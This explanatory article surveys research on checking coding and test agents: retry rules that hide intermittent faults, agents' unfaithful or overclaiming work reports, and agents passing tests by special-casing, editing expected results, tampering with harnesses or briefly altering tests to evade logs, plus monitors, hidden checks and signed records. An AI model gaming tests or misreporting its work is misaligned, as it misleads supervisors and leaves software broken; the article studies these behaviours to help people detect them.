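Retrying a failed test is normal because many failures come from a slow network or a busy machine. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026), 67.73% of 52,610 rerun builds were flaky, meaning they could pass or fail on the same code. But real faults can also cause intermittent failures.

Suppose the shop really does charge the wrong price when two customers order at once, and this fault makes the test fail in 30% of independent runs. The agent runs the test up to three times, and stops and reports a pass as soon as one run passes. It reports a failure only if all three runs fail, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

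| Runs | Probability | In the log | In the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70% | No failure | Pass |
| Fail, pass | 21% | One failure | Pass |
| Fail, fail, pass | 6.3% | Two failures | Pass |
| Fail, fail, fail | 2.7% | Three failures | Fail |

In 27.3% of cases, the log contains a failure that the report leaves out. If the agent followed this procedure every night, it would take 37 nights on average to report the fault, compared with about three if it ran the test once and reported the result. The delay comes from leaving out failures, not from the extra runs. An agent that always ran the test three times and reported any failure would have a 65.7% chance (1 − 0.7³) of reporting the fault on the first night.

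The calculation assumes the runs are independent. Retries a few seconds apart often share a server and a database, which can make repeated failures more likely than the table shows. The first attempt can also leave something behind that lets the second one pass.

Large projects use similar rules. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes the rule for Chromium, the open-source browser. Chromium's testing system reruns a failed test up to five times, and if any rerun passes, it labels the test "flaky" and lets the build through. Under this rule, a fault that shows in 30% of runs would block a build less than 0.1% of the time. One test labelled flaky had timed out on its first run, and developers traced the problem to a huge memory request that sometimes crashed the graphics process. The label does keep the failure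 visible, whereas a report of "all tests pass" would hide it. Haben and colleagues also found that tests that were flaky at some point triggered more than a third of all regression faults, so a test's history of flakiness is a poor reason to ignore a new failure.

Rarer faults take many more runs to detect. If a test fails once in a thousand runs, a thousand runs have only a 63.2% chance of showing a failure, according to *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025). The paper suggests a few reruns for each change and many more before a release. The report should include the number of runs, because "passed 20 times out of 20" is much stronger evidence than "passed".

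### How common unfaithful claims are

A claim in a work report is unfaithful if the record of the work contradicts or doesn't support it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies such claims in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The study uses two samples, each for a different question.

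For the random sample, the researchers checked 435 work reports, each from a different session, against the conversation and the agent's recorded actions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. The real share may be higher, because the surviving records weren't enough to settle some claims.

The other sample shows the kinds of errors. It contains only claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 of these claims into four categories and put a few in more than one.

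| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing that the check had run, then reported "All clean" |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | A plugin started in a test with a mock, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the next attempt |
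| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent named one audio component as the cause of silent playback, although no test had isolated it |

Most of these agents had done real work. One passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. A supervisor who looks only for invented test results would miss this kind of error, and would do better to check whether the real results support the agent's broader claim.

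The shares in the table probably don't hold for the random sample. Users quickly notice a plugin that hangs, but may never notice that a health check was for last week's version. The true share of misattributed evidence could therefore be higher than 8.3%.

Handling a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median three) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent work, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking. These figures include repairs to the software as well as corrections to the report.

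The developers in SWE-chat had chosen to publish their logs from public projects, and the reports cover all kinds of programming, so the 37% figure isn't an estimate for test agents in companies. Short tasks may produce fewer bad reports. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), 14 combinations of models and tools worked on small projects with one-line instructions. In 12 runs each, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut, and two did so twice.

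When agents wrongly claim success on longer work, their last test run has often passed. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave agents programming requests in series of 20 and checked each result with hidden tests. They examined 300 incorrect results that agents had submitted as complete. The agents had run tests in 99.7% of these cases, and in 61.3% the last run passed and the agent claimed success.

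An accurate report can also mislead. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's examples, an agent found two outdated tests failing. It changed a function it hadn't been asked to touch so that they passed, then reported "All 87 tests pass". The change broke behaviour that the agent had correctly added at the user's request a few steps earlier.

### Claims about how much the agent checked

The report on the shop's discount also misled by leaving out how much the agent hadn't checked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of omission with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks that includes a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each task requires a short report explaining how the agent scoped its review. All the files fit into the models' working memory.

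The researchers counted a file as read if the agent received even one line unique to that file. By this lenient standard, the 12 models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent's report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete reviews. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. In the remaining fifth, the agent disclosed the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

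One agent opened a single proof and reported reading all 240 in full. In another report, an agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true but misleading, because it had never opened 85 of them. An agent that works on software tests can mislead in the same way by writing that it "analysed the full suite" when it has only listed the files.

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that disclosed their gaps missed even more, 76.8%, but readers of their reports could at least tell that the review was incomplete. Unread material explains much of the difference, because agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when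 they hadn't.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether delegation helps. In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, they required subagents in half and prohibited them in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files read, at least in part | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
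| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough and misleading reports rarer overall. But when a gap remained, the agent was less likely to disclose it, so a supervisor who delegates this way has even less reason to assume that a review is complete because the report mentions no gaps.

File review differs from test execution because a test runner produces a count and an exit code that software can store, while no comparable record appears automatically when an agent skips a file. The researchers also chose demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The results apply most directly when a test agent has to read many files, for example to find stale tests in a suite of 1,400 or to match tests to requirements.

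### Reports that admit unfinished work

Disclosed gaps may also indicate that the rest of a report is more reliable. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared 61 final reports with the record of the work. Nine of the 40 reports in which agents claimed completion conflicted with the record, compared with none of the 21 in which they admitted partial completion or failure.

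Several of the nine concerned code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The discount report has the same weakness, because the agent corrected `total` and then reran only the pricing tests.

Even with no contradictions found in 21 reports, the true rate could still be above one in ten. An agent can also admit one gap and overlook another. But if a supervisor has time to check only some reports, those that claim everything is finished are the place to start. All these reports were the agents' own accounts, not answers to direct questions about a shortcut.

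### Checking reports automatically

Software can do some of this checking before a person reads the report. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the record of the work it describes. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for evidence on each one and labels the claim faithful or unfaithful. It also quotes the evidence and gives a reason for each label. Its instructions draw on the four categories of error, so it checks what the agent observed, which version or file the evidence belongs to, how much the result covers and whether any evidence supports the explanation.

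For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 score | 93.1% | 80.4% |

The F1 score combines the first two measures, and macro-F1 averages it over faithful and unfaithful claims. One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this, but the simple question didn't. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm about an agent's claim that an installation had created a file. It flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed, although the installation normally creates it.

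The score measures agreement with the researchers' own labels, so any mistakes in those labels make it less accurate. The detector still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, and it can check a claim only against the record it receives. If a test expects the wrong price and passes, the claim "the test passed" is faithful even though the software is wrong. A high score therefore doesn't mean that models can recognise faulty software. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

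### A report that a supervisor can check

Yang and colleagues recommend stating, with each claim of success, the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and what remains unverified. Gao similarly ties a result to the exact code, the check and the operation that produced it. A practical format lists the command, program version, result and scope for each claim, then what the agent didn't do.

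The poor report on the shop's discount was "The new discount works and all tests pass." The corrected report begins with three claims:

| Claim | Command | Version | Result | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total` takes 10% off from €100 and 20% off from €200, as the pricing rules require | `pytest tests/pricing` | b72c, the current one | 40 passed | Orders in euros without gift cards |
| Checkout charged the discounted price before the last correction | `pytest tests/checkout` | a41f | 273 passed at the first attempt | Card payments, using a mock of the payment service |
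| Two simultaneous orders sometimes fail | `pytest tests/checkout -k simultaneous` | a41f | One failure, then one pass | Two customers, cause unknown |

It then lists what is missing:

- **Not run on the current version:** all 280 checkout tests.
- **Not selected:** 1,080 tests, including those for invoices and refunds.
- **Skipped:** five gift card tests, because the agent has no login for the service.
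- **Unknown:** an order of 500 items, which ran out of time after 60 seconds.
- **Undecided:** whether the discount applies before or after a gift card.

The supervisor can read the corrected report in about a minute and then have the checkout tests run on the current version, arrange a test login and ask the shop's manager about gift cards. The agent can also run the simultaneous-order test 20 more times. If the fault appears in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that all 20 pass is less than 0.1%.

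The format shouldn't encourage agents to withdraw every claim they can't fully prove. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding only the avoidance of false claims favours saying less. A report that "the discount may or may not work" couldn't be contradicted, but it would leave out 40 useful results. Nobody has yet tested whether reports in a format like this lead supervisors to better decisions.

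As with the delegation record, software should fill in as much of the form as it can. It can copy the command, the version and the counts from the test runner, and calculate how many tests never ran by comparing the results with the full suite. The agent then supplies only the claim, the scope and its doubts. This removes many chances for error, provided the agent can't change the files the software copies from.

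## Altered tests and records the agent cannot edit

A report that copies its numbers from the test runner is accurate about what ran. But an agent that can edit the tests, the runner's settings or the program can affect the test results.

Suppose the shop's rules give 20% off orders of €200 or more, but nobody has added that discount to `total`. The function still takes off 10%, so the tests `total(200) == 160` and `total(500) == 400` fail. An agent told to get the tests to pass can add the missing discount. It can also change the expected results to 180 and 450, change the settings so the two tests no longer run, or make `total` recognise those two amounts and return what the tests expect. This last method is called special-casing. In all four cases, the runner reports no failures.

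A model that writes a fault-enforcing test usually lacks the right answer. In the cases covered here, the agent has the rule but makes the test pass without following it.

### Why agents take shortcuts

"Make the tests pass" and "add the discount" are normally the same request. They differ when the discount is hard to add or the test is wrong, and an agent that takes the first instruction literally then has a reason to cheat.

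Training can strengthen this tendency. Developers commonly train coding agents by having them attempt many programming problems, testing the results and rewarding the attempts that pass. The Qwen Team at Alibaba (2026) explains in *The Verification Horizon* that such a reward depends only on the final state of the files. An attempt that passes by using a shortcut therefore receives the same reward as one that repairs the program.

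The team used software to check attempts by Qwen-Turbo, one of its own models, for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Overall, 60% of the attempts passed.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of attempts | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Fits the program to the tests it can see, for example by special-casing | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Repository-history mining | Searches the project's saved history for the repair | 21.1% | 56.6% |
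| Evaluator-aware patching | Chooses changes by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changes the test settings or environment instead of the program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| External fix lookup | Searches outside sources for information about the repair | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Obtains the finished repair and uses it | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Changes the tests or their expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

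Some of this would be ordinary work in other circumstances, since developers routinely read a project's history and adjust test settings. The team had already removed later repairs from the history and blocked network access where a problem didn't need it. It takes the low pass rates in most rows as a sign that these measures worked. The rates may also be low because agents turn to shortcuts mainly on problems they are already failing.

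The team then trained the model with a monitor that reduced the reward for suspicious attempts. On three benchmarks, the share of attempts that triggered the monitor fell from 37.8% to 1.3%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team used the same monitor to train the model and to measure the result, so the 60.5% may include attempts that used shortcuts the monitor doesn't detect.

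An agent can also distort the test environment while trying to be helpful. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes tests that passed only because an agent had written its own replacement for a missing component. Telling agents not to do this made it less common, but some agents broke the rule just after quoting it.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Shortcuts are hard to count because somebody normally has to judge whether each pass was legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. In the shop's case, the rules would price a €200 order at €160, while the altered test would expect €161. An agent that follows the rules fails the test, so any agent that passes has cheated.

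The benchmark has two kinds of impossible task. A "one-off" task changes a single expected result. A "conflicting" task has tests that require different results for the same input.

GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which uses real projects, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, which uses short programming problems. The instructions for both told the model to leave the tests alone and to stop if it found a flawed one. The models cheated by editing tests, special-casing test inputs, making comparisons always return true, and having a function return different answers on different calls.

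Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce cheating. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from special-casing them. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable problems. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on the conflicting short tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger ones.

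Letting agents flag a task for a person and stop worked better for some models. With this option, GPT-5's cheating on the larger conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating changed much less. These models are now old, but it is easy to tell a test agent that "this test contradicts the rules" is an acceptable result.

### Truthgate

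In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the short impossible tasks to three current Claude models. Each agent worked in a closed container. After the container stopped, software outside it copied the agent's files, reran the tests and ran hidden checks based on the original specification. A separate program, also outside the container, kept a signed log of every tool call.

| Model | Impossible tasks passed | Cheating rate | 95% interval |
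|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 | 21.7% | 16.3% to 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 | 2.8% | 1.2% to 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 | 1.7% | 0.5% to 5.9% |

Half of these tasks were conflicting, and no model passed any of them. On the one-off tasks alone, Sonnet cheated 43% of the time. Every cheat was a special case in the program.

Ghosh studied these 46 cheats together with nine from a test of a monitoring notice, 55 in all. The median cheat came at the model's fourth turn, and 16 were in the agent's first version of the program, before it had run any test. A supervisor who watches for a long run of failures would therefore miss many of them.

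#### One added sentence

Ghosh then added a single sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated the same 60 one-off tasks.

| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| A notice that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript | 8 |
| "A person will review your work and the test results afterwards." | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

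The sentences hardly affected honest work. Sonnet passed 28 or 29 of the 30 solvable tasks with each sentence and 29 without one, but 30 tasks are too few to reveal anything but a large loss.

Ghosh tested whether the notices had moved the cheating somewhere the model thought nobody was looking, by giving Sonnet a second command line and falsely telling it that nobody recorded or reviewed its use. Sonnet cheated on four of the 60 tasks, compared with six when it had only the recorded tools, and never used the "private" command line to write the cheat. The experiment could easily have missed a small shift, but not a return to the original rate.

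The most effective sentence doesn't mention an observer, so the threat of being caught probably isn't the whole explanation. The effect may also depend on the model. In *From prompt rules to failing tests*, Gillen found that an instruction file that worked on a current model failed almost every time on the previous generation. Teams that rely on such a sentence should retest it whenever they change models.

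#### Disclosure and detection

When Ghosh asked the agents for a final report, they named the special case in all 55 cheats. In one report, Sonnet explained that it had hard-coded a case as `False` although its own calculation had given a different answer. During the work, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats unprompted, mostly because they wrote no visible text. Haiku mentioned two of its three.

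Asking for a report is therefore worthwhile and takes little effort. But Ghosh explicitly asked for anything the user should know, and the agents had just added one obvious special case to a single function. Reports on long, ordinary jobs contain unfaithful claims much more often than this result suggests.

Ghosh also compared two ways of detecting the cheats. A judge, another copy of Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55, even when it read only the final reports. It also flagged five of 202 honest runs. Fixed rules applied to the external record caught 27 cheats and flagged five honest runs. One rule searched the program for values from the tests, so it missed special cases that the agent had written as general-looking conditions.

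The signed log showed that in three runs, Sonnet temporarily changed a test so that it passed, ran it and then restored the original, which couldn't be seen in the finished files. The log can also make an agent look worse than it was. In a pilot with a small Qwen model, a label based only on actions marked nine runs as falsely claiming success, although in all nine the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so.

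Ghosh recorded predictions before the paid experiments, and several of them failed:

- The external record would catch cheats that the judge missed. In the pilot, the judge caught all 11 and the fixed rules caught one.
- The rule that looked for test values would catch at least 80% of cheats. It caught 45%.
- The judge would do at least 30 percentage points worse if it saw only the final report. It did equally well.

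The failed predictions make the results more credible, because Ghosh also wrote Tracekit, the logging tool used in the experiments, and two of those predictions would have supported keeping such a record if they had been right. The best argument for Tracekit comes from a scripted demonstration in which a judge read a transcript that the agent could edit and missed actions that were preserved in the signed log. In 40 runs where Sonnet could have edited its own transcript, it never did.

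The experiments used single functions, models from one company and a judge from the same family. Ghosh tested the added sentences only on Sonnet and tried just one wording of each. GPT-5 cheated much more on real projects than on short problems, so Sonnet's 21.7% is not a reliable estimate for a test agent working on a large program.

### Solvable tasks

An agent given an impossible task can only fail or cheat. Open tampering seems rarer when an honest solution exists. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) had four coding agents work on 20 small programs, with and without a one-page file of rules. In 504 steps, no agent marked a test to be skipped, and an agent's version of the tests never passed when the program's original tests failed.

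Agents edited test files in 445 of the steps, which was normal because the tasks asked for new tests. But in 45 steps they also removed a total of 101 lines containing checks from existing test files. The count doesn't show how many removals were justified. A search for skipped tests would have found nothing, so a supervisor who relied on that alone would have missed all the removals.

The more serious failure in Dhuri's study involved no tampering. OpenAI's Codex CLI passed an average of 67.7% of the hidden tests with the rules file and 99.0% without it. In 11 of 36 steps with the file, it reported the task complete with all tests passing while the program failed more than half of the hidden tests. One rule required a unique key on any request that a customer might send twice. Codex also required a key on requests where the task hadn't asked for one, and the tests it wrote supplied the key.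 The hidden tests didn't, so the program rejected their requests.

Dhuri considers this reading of the rule defensible, and the other three agents read it differently. An agent bases its own tests on its interpretation of the task, so they can all pass even when that interpretation is wrong.

Agents may also leave other people's shortcuts in place. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved test hack in a repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the hack. A shortcut that gets past one review can therefore stay in a program for a long time.

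### The parts of an independent record

An independent record consists of logs, file histories and test reruns that the agent can't change. Two simple checks distinguish the honest way of passing the shop's discount tests from the other three. The first is to rerun the original tests with their original settings, and the second is to run a hidden test, `total(300) == 240`.

| How the agent got a pass | Original tests | Hidden test |
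|---|---|---|
| Added the 20% discount | Pass | Passes |
| Changed the expected results | Fail | Fails |
| Stopped the two tests from running | Fail | Fails |
| Special-cased €200 and €500 | Pass | Fails |

A fuller record has six parts, and each proves something different.

| Part | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Protected tests | The program passes tests that the agent couldn't change | That it handles other inputs |
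| Hidden checks | The program handles cases the agent hasn't seen | That the checks interpret the requirements correctly |
| Rerun on a clean copy | The pass doesn't depend on something left on the agent's machine | That the program will work with the live system's old data |
| File history | Which lines differ between saved versions | What happened between saves, or why |
| Signed tool calls | Which commands the agent sent, and that nobody has altered the log since | That the commands were right, or what else they set off |
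| Signed test results | That a particular signer issued this result for this version | That the tests expect the right answers |

**Protected tests.** The agent can read and run a copy of the tests, as long as the official result comes from another copy. Zhong and colleagues did this in their read-only experiment by restoring the original tests before scoring. The agent can still propose edits for a person to approve.

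**Hidden checks** are the main defence against special-casing. Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* describes an extreme case from a benchmark called SpecBench. An agent was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It produced 2,900 lines that mostly stored the expected outputs of known tests, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

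*TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, looks for values in a program that match the tests' inputs or expected outputs, then changes a suspicious input slightly to see whether the program still works. A hidden check stops being useful once the agent learns its input and expected result, so a team should replace any check after sending those details to the agent.

**Reruns on a clean copy.** Ghosh's software copied the files only after the agent's container had stopped, so nothing the agent had left running could interfere. But a clean copy still includes any replacement component the agent saved in the project, so the rerun has to install outside components from their official source.

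Version control normally records a file only when somebody saves a version, so it has no record of a test that an agent changes and then restores between saved versions. In later experiments, Ghosh's software also took a fingerprint, or hash, of every file after each tool call. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character does.

A program outside the agent's container signs each logged tool call with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry hasn't changed. When Ghosh removed four entries from a log and corrected the list of fingerprints that came with it, the log still failed the check. But the signature doesn't show who had access to the secret key. Ghosh acknowledges that outsiders have to take the author's word that the agent had no access.

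A log of commands can also leave out their side effects. In one run, a routine command to list installed packages probably triggered an attempt to connect to the internet. The attempt didn't appear in the transcript, but a counter in the operating system recorded it.

**Signed test results.** A useful result identifies the exact program, tests and log behind it by their fingerprints. Someone who doubts a Truthgate verdict can recheck it in four steps:

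1. Verify the signatures on the log and the verdict.
2. Compare each recorded tool call with its signed fingerprint.
3. Compare the evidence files with the fingerprints in the verdict.
4. Apply the same rules to the evidence again and see whether they give the same verdict.

All 1,275 verdicts in Ghosh's first main study passed this recheck. Teams can use existing formats for such statements. The open specification in-toto defines signed statements about software, and SLSA covers how to record where and how the software was built.

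### Agreed examples kept as data

Protected tests are useful only if somebody has agreed that they are right, and long test files are hard to read. *Tests as data* (Matteo Vaccari, 2026) reports interviews with 26 developers at the software consultancy Thoughtworks who used coding agents heavily. The developers didn't fully trust their tests, even those they had reviewed, because agents later rewrote the tests along with the code.

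Vaccari argues that developers become the customers of code that AI writes, so their main agreement with the agent should consist of examples a customer could read. The examples should be in data files, separate from the code that runs them. For the shop, such a file might look like this:

```
order    price
-5       error
99       99
100      90
200      160
300      240
```

The shop's manager can check this without knowing how to program. If an agent changes 160 to 180, the manager sees one changed number in a file that should change only when the prices do. The team can require the manager's approval for any edit to that file. The same change would be much easier to miss in a large rewrite of ordinary test code.

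The agent can still do much of the work. In *A Harness for Behaviour*, a talk from May, Vaccari (2026) proposes that AI build the program that runs the examples and draft the first table, which a person then checks and extends. That program also needs protection from edits, because the agent could otherwise make it ignore a row. Some rows should also stay hidden from the agent, because it can special-case visible examples as easily as any other test.

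Vaccari's proposal draws on experience and older testing practices. The interviews show why developers want something like it, but not whether it catches more faults. Some tests don't fit in a table, and people can approve a wrong example. In one table from the talk, a shop must restock when an order takes its stock below a safe level, buying enough to reach twice that level. With a safe level of 10 and nine items left, the shop should order 11, but the table gives 20. A reader can find this mistake with simple arithmetic, but it would be much harder to spot if the numbers were spread across ten test functions.

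## How a supervisor challenges a test result

The wrong number in the restocking table was easy to find because a reader could work out the right one independently. A supervisor can check an agent's claims about its tests in the same way. In a useful challenge, the supervisor picks one claim, states what would show it to be false, and obtains a result that the agent didn't choose.

Suppose an agent reports that orders from €100 get 10% off. The claim is false if an order of exactly €100 doesn't cost €90, so the supervisor runs `total(100)` on the current version of the program. The agent can also run it, as long as the supervisor reads the result in the independent record. Asking the agent to "please double-check the discount" is a much weaker challenge, because the agent may pick an order of €150, which can get the right discount even if an order of €100 doesn't.

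### Asking the agent whether it is sure

To challenge a test result, many people would ask the agent "Are you sure?" Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 problems in mathematics and reasoning, and asked this question after the models had answered. In a separate run, they told the models "You are wrong!" whether or not the answer was right.

| Model | Correct at first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
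|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked if it was sure, GPT-5.2 changed 72 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only six wrong ones. Newer models have replaced all four models tested and may change their answers less readily. But asking any model if it is sure gives it no new evidence, so its reply mostly shows how it responds to doubt.

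Unlike these models, a test agent can run more checks before it replies, but it still chooses the checks itself. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents checked almost every solution they completed but detected only 61% of the wrong ones. Solutions were wrong 93% of the time when a check reported an error, but right only 52% of the time when it reported none.

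Those last two figures depend on how often the work is right, and only about a third of the solutions were right before checking. If four in five had been right, with the same rates of detection and false alarm, a check that found no error would have been correct about 90% of the time, and a reported error would have been real about 60% of the time. An agent's finding of no error is therefore least reliable on difficult work, where a supervisor most needs it.

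These checks miss errors partly because the agent repeats its mistake in the check. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analyses 249 failed attempts at engineering simulations. In 71 of them, the program and the agent's reference calculation shared an error or an untested assumption. In one case, Kimi K3 had the correct expected value and replaced it with a calculation that matched its wrong output.

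### The argument behind a test

A supervisor can't challenge a claim without knowing what the test is supposed to show. *Test Design and Review Argumentation in AI-Assisted Test Generation* (Enoiu and Feldt, 2026) proposes attaching a short argument to each test. The argument states the goal the test serves, the claim it supports, the reason it is needed and the evidence a reviewer can inspect. It also depends on a warrant, the principle that connects the reason and evidence to the claim, which people often leave unstated.

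The main example comes from a program that protects a reactor. When a measurement leaves its safe range, the program sends a trip signal, which starts a shutdown. The test supplies a reading of −56 with no equipment errors and checks that the program sends the signal.

| Part | In this test |
|---|---|
| Goal | Check a requirement and find faults at the boundary |
| Claim | The controller sends the trip signal when the temperature is below the threshold |
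| Reason | The lower threshold is critical to safety, so it needs a test at the boundary |
| Evidence | The requirement's number, the input and expected output, and the execution logs |
| Warrant (not spelled out in the example) | A controller that responds correctly at −56 responds correctly around and below the threshold |

The weakest part of the argument is the warrant, the inference from the test result to the claim. Suppose the controller should trip below −55, readings are whole degrees, and the test checks that it trips at −56. A controller that trips at every temperature would pass, as would one with its threshold wrongly set to −40. So would a controller that trips at −56 but not at −80, which directly contradicts the claim. A second test at −55, where the controller should not trip, rules out the first two faults, and a third at −80, where it should, exposes the last.

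The evidence for a test result can also be flawed. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which deals with safety arguments, splits the claim that a test process is sound into three: the expected result is sound, the procedure is sound, and the tested software is the actual software. A log from last week's version would not support the third claim, even if the table above were otherwise perfect.

Enoiu and Feldt's other example is a test with two equipment errors at once, near the edge of the safe range. The specification doesn't cover this combination, but the test exists because a related project had trouble with something similar. With the argument, a supervisor can see why these otherwise arbitrary-looking inputs were chosen, that the test is exploratory, and that somebody has to decide what the program should do.

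*Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) applies an older scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which also includes a rebuttal, the source of doubt about the claim. A rebuttal would be a good field to add, because an agent that has to write "false if the controller also trips at −55" has nearly written the supervisor's challenge. Enoiu and Feldt's scheme is still a proposal that they haven't used to evaluate AI assistants, and they warn that an argument in the right form may be neither correct nor useful.

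### Explanations that seem right

A model can write a plausible argument for a bad test as easily as for a good one. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, asked 27 software professionals to rate GPT-4.1's explanations of boundary tests. The explanations covered 20 pairs of inputs to four small functions, such as two similar email addresses, only one of them valid. Participants rated each explanation for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness, without being told that a model had written it. Of the ratings, 63.5% were positive, 19.5% neutral and 17% negative.

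GPT-4.1 falsely wrote in one explanation that going from the year 199 to 200 changed the year in the output from three digits to four. The outputs shown beside it were `0199-08-05` and `0200-08-05`, which both have four-digit years. The median rating for the explanation's correctness was 3 out of 5, so at least half of those who rated it didn't mark it as incorrect. In a follow-up interview, one participant warned that people might focus only on what the explanation covers and stop drawing their own conclusions.

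The study measured how good the explanations seemed, not whether they helped anyone find a fault. The researchers recruited participants through their contacts, and six of the 27 didn't finish the survey. The explanations were limited to 150 characters, and a later trial without the limit produced more informative ones.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers small functions with assertions written by older models and asked whether each assertion was correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, with about the same confidence in both cases. One incorrect assertion, about the elements two lists share, looked sensible but failed on the right answer when a shared element appeared twice in the first list. Running it once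 on such a list would have exposed the mistake.

Comments explaining the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. Poor comments led to lower accuracy than accurate ones did. They also raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment.

Longer explanations don't always make people more likely to agree with an AI. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 34 participants saw an AI's recommendations to accept or reject code changes. Participants trusted the system most when it gave full explanations, but agreed with it most often, 89% of the time, when it gave only brief review comments. The fuller explanations may have led participants to question the recommendations more. The study didn't test wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether the extra disagreement was justified.

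*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that explanations help only insofar as they let people verify the answer. By that standard, "this test ensures robust handling of discount boundaries" is useless. A better explanation is "Pricing rule 4 starts the discount at €100, so compare €99 with €100", because the reader can look up the rule and run both orders.

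### Twelve kinds of overreliance

Enoiu lists twelve ways in which people can rely too much on a test agent. The list is a working taxonomy from one author's perspective, without case-study evidence, so it doesn't show how common each one is. The questions and checks below are one way to use the list.

| Overreliance on | Question to ask | Check that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Test goal | Is this what needed testing? | Compare the goal with the original request |
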